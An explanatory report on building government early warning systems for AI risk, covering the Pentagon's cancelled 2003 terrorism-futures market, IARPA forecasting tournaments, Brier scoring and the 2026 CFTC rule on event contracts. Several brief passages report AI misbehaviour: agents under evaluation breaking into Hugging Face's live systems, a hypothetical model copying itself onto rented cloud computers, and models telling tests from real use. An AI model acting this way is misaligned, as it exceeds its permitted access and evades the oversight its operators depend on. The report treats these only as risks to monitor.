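# Government Early Warning Systems for AI Risk: Lessons from State Forecasting Programmes

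## What does a government early warning system do?

An early warning system collects signs of a coming danger, assesses them, warns the people who can act, and links the warning to a response. Governments have run such systems for storms, floods and famines for decades, but they are only starting to do so for artificial intelligence (AI). Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, told a summit in September 2026 that Australia has an early warning system for cyber threats but nothing as formal for AI, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). A few weeks earlier, in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, had asked the US government to build one for AI.

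The case for an early warning system rests on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. A warning system can let officials decide in advance how much evidence each response requires, though it does not remove the dilemma.

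### Four steps

The standard definition comes from disaster management. *Early warning system*, an entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, a warning from an official source, and preparedness to respond. For AI, it is more convenient to follow the information through four steps. First, someone must collect the signs, such as test results from AI companies, accounts of accidents and intelligence about foreign laboratories. Someone must then judge what the signs mean together and how likely the danger is. Next, an office must warn a person with the power to act, in terms that person can use. Finally, that person must respond, preferably with measures the government planned beforehand.

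The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a working example from food aid. Agencies use weather data, satellite images and crop reports to forecast where food will run short. When the forecast reaches a set level, they give cash to households in those areas before families start skipping meals or selling what they own. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that responses of this kind improve diets and reduce distress sales. Rainfall and crop condition are indicators, observable things that an agency tracks because a change in them suggests the danger is nearer. The set level is a trigger, the point at which a response agreed beforehand begins.

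UNDRR adds that failure in one component could cause the whole system to fail. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if a government spent its entire budget on making the judging step perfect, that figure would rise only to 51%.

Early warning has failed at different points. Easterly recalls that in the summer of 2001, US agencies had a memo about people of interest at Arizona flight schools and knew that two Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country, but nobody connected the information in time. That was mostly a failure to judge the evidence. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor correctly judged that cold weather could damage the seals on its rockets, but their warning did not stop the launch.

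Responses can also fail because they were designed for a different disaster. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. They suggest asking similar questions about AI now. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today, who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let it order a shutdown? In a small pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities against a library of crises. In some cases of lost control over an AI system, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them would void the response. The research team produced the ratings itself and covered only a fifth of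 the capabilities on its list, so the exact count means little, but the pilot does suggest that the response step depends on several capabilities all working.

### What there is to warn about

An AI warning system would have at least four dangers to watch for. The first is cyberattack: a model that finds flaws in software can serve attackers as well as defenders, and the United Nations panel reports that one uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another is help with biological weapons, which several companies could not rule out when they tested the models they released in 2025, so that they added safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues. Then there is loss of control over AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision and that might work against their operators' instructions in ways nobody can correct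 in time. Last comes rapid automation of AI research itself, which could compress many years of progress into months, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains, and so shorten the time a government has to prepare for anything else. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

### Forecasts, measurements and incident reports

Governments receive information about these dangers in three forms. A forecast is about a future event, such as whether an AI-assisted attack will cut off power to a large city before 2028. A measurement is about what a model can do now, such as whether it can break into a test network without human help. An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm.

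Forecasts give the most notice, but they are also the hardest to check because the events they predict are the furthest away. Nobody can know whether a forecast about 2028 was accurate until 2028, and officials have to decide before then.

Measurements are firmer, and the usual one is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas. The United Nations panel reports that the best success rate on CyberGym, which asks an AI agent to reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel also cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Such a trend is a natural indicator, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that it is still difficult to infer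 a level of risk from benchmark results, because benchmarks often miss capabilities that matter and the study of how AI could cause disaster is young. Bengio and colleagues also note that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

Incident reports have the advantage of describing real events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and for several days OpenAI did not realise that the agents were its own. Easterly, who recounts the case in the Oman Observer, notes that it is easy to dismiss because nobody suffered consequential harm. The lack of such harm also makes the case useful as a warning. The delay matters just as much, because a company cannot report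 its agents' involvement in an incident until it knows about it.

Mengesha and colleagues describe how governments can rely less on forecasts by measuring AI capabilities. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer or a state specifies in advance a dangerous capability (the "if") and a safety measure that follows when a model reaches it (the "then"). Evaluations act as tripwires, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. But if a response takes two years to build and the tripwire gives six months' notice, somebody must decide to start building well before the test result comes in, and that decision rests on a forecast, even if it is an unwritten one.

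### Markets and polls

Prediction markets are one of two methods for drawing forecasts from a crowd that recur in government programmes. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins a US presidential election and nothing otherwise. A price of $0.30 implies roughly a 30% chance of a Republican win. The price moves because people who disagree with it expect to profit by trading. A trader who believes the chance is 50% expects the contract to pay 50 cents on average, so she buys it at 30 cents and pushes the price up, while a trader who believes the chance is 10% sells and pushes it down.

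A prediction market needs enough traders. Most markets match buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does, so someone who wants to trade on an obscure question may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule to solve this problem. Under this rule, software always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. This matters more to governments than to betting companies because many of the questions that interest intelligence agencies are obscure.

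In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly on a platform instead of trading, and a formula combines them. If one forecaster answers 40% and another 10%, the plain average is 25%. If the first has a much better record and the formula gives her three times the weight, the result is 32.5%. Some formulas also push the combined figure away from 50%, on the reasoning that each person holds only part of the evidence, which leaves the average too close to 50%. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into about 84% (49 to 9). When the outcome is known, each forecaster receives a score for accuracy. The idea came from weather forecasting, as Pavel Atanasov recounts in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*.

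In a forecasting tournament, many people or teams forecast the same questions, and organisers score the forecasts against the outcomes. People whose past scores put them in roughly the top 2% of a large tournament are called superforecasters.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts need numerical probabilities to be scored, but officials tend to write in words. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. A forecast that uses those words is therefore very hard to prove wrong.

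With numbers, one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The most common overall measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored three well-known poll-based models of the 2024 US presidential election daily over the last month of the campaign. They averaged between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as forecasting 0.5 every day.

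The score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and says so can expect a score of 0.16. If she rounds up to 1, she can expect a worse score of 0.20.

Some studies use a two-sided version, which adds the squared gaps for "it happens" and "it does not happen". This doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so the forecast of 0.8 scores 0.08 or 1.28 and the constant 0.5 scores 0.5. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018), which used questions from a US intelligence tournament, reports scores on this scale, from 0 to 2. Scores from two programmes can be compared directly only if both used the same version.

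A forecaster can get a good Brier score on rare disasters without giving a usable warning of any of them. If 10 of 100 possible disasters happen, a forecaster who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.09 (lower is better). A forecaster who answers 0% every time scores 0.10, nearly as good. Both do much better than a forecaster who answers 50% every time, who scores 0.25.

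A warning office also needs a cruder measure, a count of hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a warning that the danger followed, a miss is a danger that came without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning after which nothing happened. To sort probability forecasts this way, someone must first choose a trigger, the probability at which the office issues a warning. Lowering the trigger catches more real dangers but produces more false alarms. If the office warns at 20%, even perfectly calibrated forecasts of 20% will be false alarms four times in five. Acting on such a warning can still be right if the harm that the response prevents is more than five times what the response costs. A successful response looks the same as a false alarm in this count, because in both cases a warning was issued and no disaster followed.

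### Three episodes

Much of the evidence on how governments handle forecasts of this kind comes from three episodes in the United States. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for contracts on political events in the Middle East, before it opened, after a public outcry. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored tournaments that tested how well crowds can forecast and found unusually accurate forecasters. The agencies also ran their own forecasting platforms, which tested whether analysts would pass forecasts on to policymakers. Analysts hardly used the results in finished intelligence, the reviewed reports that agencies send to policymakers.

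## Why was the Pentagon's market on attacks cancelled?

The Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) and its parent research programme, FutureMAP, on 29 July 2003, one day after two senators accused the Pentagon of planning a market in terrorism. PAM was to be an exchange for contracts on events in the Middle East, and its first test traders were due to start in September. FutureMAP belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's arm for risky new technology.

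Robin Hanson, the economist who invented the logarithmic market scoring rule, helped design PAM. According to his *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, the idea began in 2000 with Michael Foster, a National Science Foundation manager who persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. These markets had already forecast elections, film revenues and printer sales well. DARPA wanted to know whether they would work on its own problems, and in 2001 it gave small grants to two firms. One of them, Net Exchange of San Diego, developed PAM with Hanson and a colleague at George Mason University.

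### What PAM would have traded

Net Exchange originally planned to cover instability around the world. But the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research firm hired to judge afterwards how much instability each country had suffered, charged a high price. The team therefore narrowed the plan to Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each country and each quarter, traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement. Other contracts would cover totals such as world trade and the number of Westerners killed by terrorists. This came to about a hundred basic markets.

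The designers were most interested in combinations of events. Hanson wanted traders to forecast, for example, how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Robert Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the PAM website that combines the overthrow of Jordan's monarchy with the survival of the Iraqi regime after a month of war. Each contract pays $1 if its combination comes true.

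| | Iraqi regime survives the month | Iraqi regime falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy overthrown | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy not overthrown | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

At these prices, the implied chance of an overthrow in Jordan is 60% (0.30 ÷ 0.50) if the Iraqi regime survives the month and 10% (0.05 ÷ 0.50) if it falls. The numbers were only an illustration, but an official who saw real prices like these would learn that traders thought trouble in Jordan was more likely if the war in Iraq was long. She could not tell from the prices whether one would cause the other.

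Thin trading was a particular problem for bets on combinations of events. In an early trial, a dozen students traded with real money for a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then tested an automated market maker, the approach behind Hanson's scoring rule. In these tests, six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events (2⁸ − 1 = 255), and the market maker was the most accurate of the methods tested. However, it loses money to well-informed traders. The team had budgeted $50,000 for those losses, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

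Hanson and his colleagues considered running the market inside the government. They chose a public market because the law made it hard for agencies to make conditional payments to each other, and because no single agency was interested enough to collaborate.

### Two days in July 2003

FutureMAP's funding was already in danger. In 2002 DARPA had placed the programme in its Information Awareness Office, led by John Poindexter, a retired admiral notorious for his part in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. The same office ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for patterns of terrorist activity. This alarmed senators who cared about privacy, and by the summer of 2003 the Senate had removed all the office's funding from its version of the defence budget, though the House had not.

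Meanwhile the PAM team was looking for traders, so Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, created a website. In the faint background of a sample screen, he included the possible assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a possible missile attack by North Korea, which Hanson describes as "colorful examples". DARPA had also chosen a lurid example in May, when it described FutureMAP to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

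On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to condemn the programme. In a press release the next day, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), Wyden's office said the website "planned to offer" contracts on Arafat's assassination, the North Korean attack and the overthrow of the King of Jordan. John Schoen reported in *Pentagon kills ‘terror futures market’* that Dorgan called the market "unbelievably stupid" and that Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, called it "an incentive actually to commit acts of terrorism". On 29 July John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that he and the programme's director had agreed by phone to stop it. Poindexter soon resigned, and two months later all of the office's research ended.

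Hanson argues that the charge was false because the team never planned bets on individual terrorist attacks. He complains that in the day between the accusation and the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked whether it was true or whether the team could cut the offending parts. Schoen quotes a statement that DARPA issued late on 28 July, in which it praised markets as forecasting tools and promised to re-evaluate the programme before spending more, so Hanson is not quite right to say that the agency said nothing. However, the parts of the statement that Schoen quotes did not correct the senators' account.

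The senators mistook an illustration for the main plan, so the charge was exaggerated, but the team had invited it because Net Exchange had published that illustration itself. Looney confirms that PAM did not officially list assassinations as a likely market, and most of the hundred basic markets concerned things like economic growth. But Schoen, who interviewed Polk, described Arafat's assassination as a possible contract, and the team did plan to let people trade on total deaths from terrorism.

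A year later, Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, still described PAM in those terms, as a project that would have let investors bet on political events "including terrorist attacks". Their analysis starts with how quickly the project collapsed. The hostile newspaper coverage and the cancellation both came the day after the press conference. The editorials they cite have titles such as "A brainless scheme" and "Dr. Strangelove caught in bizarre betting parlor", and one newspaper was still publishing arguments against the market in mid-August, more than two weeks after it was cancelled.

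### Profiting from a death

Critics made several objections in those two days, some much better than others. Wyden objected that trading in corn futures is "morally fine" but trading in terrorism and atrocities is "morally over the line". Looney replies that most PAM contracts would have covered matters such as the growth of the Saudi economy outside oil, and that every market has speculators. This shows that few contracts would have been offensive, but not that those few would have been acceptable. Someone who held the Arafat contract would have profited from his murder, and the US government would have paid the winnings.

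A stronger reply is that investors already profit from violent deaths. Looney notes that oil prices swing with each assassination attempt in the Middle East, and nobody proposes to close the oil market. But the oil market exists for other reasons, while a market on an assassination can be justified only by the information it produces. The case for it therefore depends on whether its forecasts would save lives, and in 2003 nobody had evidence that they would.

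The objection is mostly to paying people for correctly predicting events such as assassinations. Prediction polls reward accurate forecasters with better scores, and the intelligence agencies' later classified market used points instead of money.

### Attackers who bet on their own plots

Daschle worried that terrorists would buy contracts on an attack, carry it out and collect the payout. PAM's limits on bets make this implausible. A terrorist who staked $50 on an attack priced at 5 cents could have won at most $1,000, and less in practice because the software would have raised the price as he bought. Looney points out that a terrorist who wants to profit can already bet against shares, and that the US stock market fell 4.9% after the attacks of September 2001.

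Polk also told Schoen that terrorists who bet on their own attack would provide a warning, because they would push the price far above its usual level and people would ask why. This reply fits badly with the one about small stakes. If each trader can bet only a few tens of dollars, a terrorist has little to gain from an attack, but also little reason to place the bet that is supposed to provide the warning. Raising the limits enough to tempt him would create a real reward for an attack. DARPA had also promised traders that it would not be able to identify them, so investigators would have seen a suspicious price without knowing who was behind it.

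### Manipulated prices and public ones

An enemy might also spread rumours or trade at a loss to mislead American officials. So many people raised this concern that the Net Exchange team started laboratory experiments on price manipulation at the beginning of the project. Looney argues that traders who believe rumours lose their money, leave the market and stop distorting the price. This is reasonable for a market with many traders and frequent results, but less convincing for a question about a rare event, because bad traders may stay in the market for years before they lose their money.

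Looney thinks honest error is the more serious problem. Advocates of markets like to cite the Challenger explosion, after which shares in the company that had made the faulty part fell much more than those of the other main contractors, months before an official panel reached the same conclusion. But when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investors punished the same business, by then under a new owner, and its shares again fell by about 12%. Attention soon turned to foam on a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had dropped only about 3%. Looney expects similar mistakes in a market on terrorism, where two unconnected attacks close together would raise the price of a third. He concludes that DARPA "clearly oversold the plan", and that PAM would have worked best on general economic and political trends and much less well on immediate threats to national security.

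A market can also fail to give warning because officials act on its prices. Suppose the price of a contract on a friendly leader's assassination jumps and the government doubles his guard. The attack becomes less likely, so the traders who bought the contract lose money. Traders who foresee this will not push the price up, and the warning never appears. Looney dismisses the argument because PAM was unlikely to offer such contracts, but a warning system is supposed to cover such events. One remedy is a conditional contract, which Looney mentions for bets on American policy. Traders could bet on whether an attack will happen if the government takes no new precautions, and get their money back if it does take them. However, a trader whose correct warning prompts new precautions would then get only a refund.

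Looney also considers the complaint that a contract can cover only an event that somebody has thought of, and few people had thought of hijacked airliners being flown into buildings. He again answers that PAM was for background trends. This defends PAM adequately, but it does not help an office whose job is to warn of new dangers.

Finally, enemies can read a public price as easily as officials can. Looney proposes that the government take background information from public exchanges and use a closed market between agencies for sensitive questions, where its own analysts and a few selected outsiders would trade. This would keep the prices secret, but the market would have fewer traders.

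### The eight million dollars

Wyden also called PAM a waste of money at a time when schools and fire departments needed more. The $8 million he attacked was the White House's request to continue and expand the programme over the next two years. PAM itself had cost much less. Looney puts the cost of the launch at perhaps less than $1 million, and Hanson recalls that Net Exchange had spent about two-thirds of its main grant, which DARPA had originally set at $750,000.

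Wyden had a better argument than the one about price. He told Schoen that the government was not yet dealing with "communication and follow-through in the real world", and should fix those failures before paying for what he called fictional scenarios. Of the four steps of early warning, he thought agencies had failed at warning and responding, whereas PAM would have helped them only with judging. Looney quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who took the opposite view that plenty of valuable information existed before the attacks of September 2001, but there was no way to put it together.

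PAM would not have fixed what went wrong in 2001, though Surowiecki may be right about what that was, because a market can combine only what its traders know. Schoen reports that the first 100 traders would have been Middle East experts from universities and think tanks. These experts had no access to an internal memo about flight schools in Arizona. To combine that kind of information, the government would have needed something closer to Looney's closed market.

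### Bets on Iran and Maduro

Private exchanges have since grown far beyond anything DARPA planned. Carsten Oyer (2026), in *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action*, reports that monthly trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from $1.8 billion to $23.8 billion in the year to April 2026. He also describes three cases that revived the old objections:

- In June 2025 more than a dozen accounts collected over $600,000 by betting on a surprise attack on Iran hours before it happened.
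- In April 2026 federal prosecutors accused a soldier of using classified information to win $400,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces had seized in January.
- The same month, seven accounts made $1.4 million by betting that a US ceasefire with Iran was hours away.

The soldier's case is so far only an accusation, and good timing alone does not prove that the other accounts had inside information. In 2003, Daschle worried that terrorists would profit from attacks on Americans, whereas the people now under suspicion are insiders who may have known what the US government was about to do. PAM's limits would have made such bets hardly worth the risk, but $400,000 is an obvious temptation.

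The cases also show an awkward consequence of Polk's argument that a bet is a warning. If somebody with inside knowledge buys heavily a few hours before an air strike, the price may well rise, which could warn the people about to be bombed. A government that plans secret operations has good reason to dislike an accurate public market on them.

### The 2026 rule on war, terrorism and assassination

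A 2010 law lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, bar any contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026). A 2011 CFTC rule appears to ban all such contracts, but in practice the agency has judged them case by case. Exchanges can certify their own contracts and start trading without advance permission.

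On 10 June 2026 the CFTC proposed to make case-by-case review official. The proposal would drop the automatic ban, but the CFTC considered contracts on terrorism, assassination and war "highly likely" to be against the public interest. Oyer quotes its reasoning that such contracts harm national security, carry "extraordinary information leakage risks" and create "perverse incentive effects", and that these harms outweigh the value of anything the prices might reveal. Daschle made the same argument about incentives, and the concern about leaks matches the bets on Iran and Maduro. Wyden's moral objection is not among the reasons Oyer quotes.

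The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026), but it is not yet in force. The investment writer Michael Gayed reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) that it takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He says the final version has no automatic ban and keeps the proposal's main test, under which a contract "involves" an activity only if something that happens within that activity determines who gets paid.

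The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the full text of the June proposal, explains the test with examples. A contract on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but one on how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would change the amount. A contract can also involve assassination without mentioning it. One on whether Maduro is out of office by a certain date does, because his murder would settle it. To avoid this, an exchange would have to list the ways of leaving office that count, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

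### Public markets on AI-enabled attacks

The CFTC also stated in June that terrorism includes cyberattacks that cause substantial destruction or disruption, if they involve coercion or intimidation and have some connection to a political or social cause. Its example is a cyberattack by a state-sponsored or politically motivated group that shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours. The proposal makes no exception for attacks carried out by AI. If the agency applies the final rule in the same way, a public contract on whether an AI-assisted attack will cut off power to a large city before 2028 would very probably fail a review.

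Rewording a contract would not help much. One on any long power cut in New York would still count as involving terrorism, because an attack could settle it. An exchange could exclude attacks from the terms, but then the price would be useless as a warning of them. Attacks for money might not be terrorism under this definition, but they are unlawful, and the CFTC would "likely" reject contracts on unlawful activity too. The Congressional Research Service notes an exception for crime rates over a wide area and a long period, which might leave room for a contract on the yearly number of ransomware attacks. Accidents are harder to classify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, nobody was trying to coerce anyone, and it is not obvious that anyone committed a crime.

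Public markets could still offer contracts on many useful indicators. In one of the CFTC's own examples, a contract on whether the US government tightens airport screening does not involve terrorism, because the event is a lawful official act. By the same logic, an exchange could probably list contracts on whether a model passes a certain score on a hacking benchmark, or whether the government issues an emergency order about AI-enabled attacks. An AI warning office could watch those prices for free. It would need another source for the probability of the attack itself, such as a prediction poll in which nobody stakes money. The rule would not apply to such a poll, since it covers only contracts on exchanges registered with the CFTC.

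The ban's one real drawback is that it would prevent some leaks that serve the public. An AI company employee who knows of a dangerous breach the company has not disclosed could, in effect, reveal it by betting. But she would also have a reason to keep quiet until she had placed her bet, and perhaps to let the danger grow. A duty to report the breach would get the same information to the government without giving her a financial reason to wait.

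### Stakes, wording and Congress

PAM might have avoided some of its trouble with more careful wording. The Arafat and North Korea examples only illustrated a sample screen, and the team could have dropped them without changing any of its hundred basic markets. An AI warning office could not solve the problem this way, because it mainly has to ask about attacks and disasters. It can, however, run its forecasts without money, which would remove most of the moral and incentive objections. The forecasts would then lose whatever accuracy money adds, and PAM produced no evidence on how much that is.

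It is harder to know whether preparing Congress better would have saved the programme. Hanson's account mentions talks to attract traders, but no effort to explain the market to legislators beyond DARPA's report in May, which used a biological attack on Israel as an example. An early briefing might have won PAM one or two defenders. But the Senate had already voted against funding the office that housed it, for reasons unrelated to prediction markets, and the rest of that office's research ended within months. PAM might well have ended in 2003 even if the only examples on Polk's website had been oil prices. So many things went wrong at once that one cannot tell from this case alone which was decisive.

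Congress has been much slower to act against the private exchanges. In March 2026 Representative Blake Moore introduced a bill to ban contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, among other subjects. French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, argued in May that existing regulation was enough and that his colleagues lacked a "basic understanding" of it. Mark Alfred (2026) reported in *Kalshi's Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* that even restrictions the exchanges supported had stalled by September, and counted more than two dozen federal lobbyists working for Kalshi. PAM, which had no lobbyists and bets of only a few tens of dollars, was cancelled the day after the press conference.

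## How accurate were the intelligence forecasting programmes?

The winning method in the US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament had an error score about 60% lower than the plain average of forecasts from untrained volunteers who worked alone. That is a large gain, but the questions stayed open for only about three months on average. There is much weaker evidence for the more famous claim that the best amateurs beat professional analysts with access to classified information by 30%, because the study usually cited for it combined the two groups' forecasts using different methods.

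### The ACE tournament

IARPA ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015 under the name Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). In its 2010 call for proposals, IARPA asked for methods of producing "probabilistic forecasts, leading indicators, and early warning for events" from the judgments of many analysts. Early warning was therefore one of the programme's aims, although IARPA officially measured success by the accuracy of the probabilities.

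IARPA selected five teams from universities and industry (Good Authority, *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*). Each team recruited its own forecasters and combined their answers in its own way. George Mason University (2011) announced a $2.2 million contract for its team. Draper, a research laboratory in Massachusetts, led another team, whose software gave the most weight to analysts with the best record in a particular field.

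The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which all had definite answers. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. Others concerned oil prices, clashes at sea between China and Japan, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, analysed the 199 questions that closed in the first two years. These stayed open for 2 to 418 days, and for 102 on average. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the agencies picked questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

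IARPA used the two-sided Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and averaged it over the days a question was open. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the next 50, and then it happens. She scores 0.32 on each of the first 50 days and 0.02 on each of the rest, for an average of 0.17. If she had said 90% from the start, she would have scored 0.02. Averaging over days therefore rewards forecasters for being right early, as a warning system should.

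Kokotajlo explains the scores using two perfectly calibrated forecasters. One who always gives 80% to the more likely answer scores 0.32, which was about the middle of the field. One who always gives 93% scores 0.13, which was close to the best.

### Training and teams

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania. It began with 2,246 volunteers, most of them American men and all with at least a bachelor's degree. They had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy.

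Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best formulas were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. The formulas beat the average of the control group, untrained volunteers who worked alone, by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. These two margins are measured in squared errors, so they look larger than the same gaps in plain probabilities. For example, raising the probability given to the true outcome from 55% to 72% cuts the squared-error score by 60%, from 0.40 to 0.16.

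The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions, so it could test what caused the improvement. One condition was a training module that took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from the base rate (how often similar events had happened in the past), average several estimates, and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. In each of the tournament's four years, the training improved scores by 6% to 12%. Kokotajlo notes that when trained forecasters recorded which of the module's principles they had used, only the comparison with similar past events was associated with significantly better scores.

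Another condition put forecasters into online teams of up to 25 people, and later 15, who could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. The teams did roughly 10% better than forecasters working alone. There was good reason to expect the opposite, because people who confer can converge on the same mistake, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out in an average. Team members who commented more also tended to be slightly more accurate.

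### The top 2%

After the first year, the project took its 60 best performers, five from each condition, and put them into five teams of 12. These were the superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues give the average scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
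| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in its last week. This early accuracy matters more to a government that needs time to prepare than the difference on the final day. The raw averages are only roughly comparable because forecasters could choose which questions to answer. However, the superforecasters still led by a wide margin after the project adjusted for question difficulty.

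About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. If the top performers had simply been lucky in the first year, most of them would have fallen back towards the average in the second. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), who examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, also found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time".

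It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from talent. They updated their forecasts far more often than anyone else, averaging 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The project also gave them a flattering title and excellent teammates, and it did not withhold these from a random half of the top performers for comparison. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the same people would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it. An agency that copies the method should therefore copy the whole arrangement, including the teams and frequent updates, not just the selection test.

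### From many forecasts to one

The largest single gain in accuracy came from the formula that combined the forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit it with an improvement of about 35% over a plain average, compared with about 10% each for better recruitment, training and collaboration. The formula gave more weight to people with good records, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the result away from 50%.

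Suppose three people forecast whether a ceasefire will collapse by June. Ana, who has an excellent record, says 80%. Ben, whose record is ordinary, says 60%. Carl said 10% two months ago and has not logged in since.

1. The plain average is 50%.
2. The formula drops Carl's forecast because it is out of date, and gives Ana three times Ben's weight. The average is now (3 × 80% + 60%) ÷ 4 = 75%.
3. The formula squares the odds. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, which become 9 to 1, or 90%.

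The plain average scores 0.50 whether the ceasefire collapses or holds. The final forecast scores 0.02 if the ceasefire collapses and 1.62 if it holds. The weights and the squaring are invented for this example. The project tuned its own formula on past questions so that, over many forecasts, the gains from more extreme probabilities outweighed the occasional large penalty.

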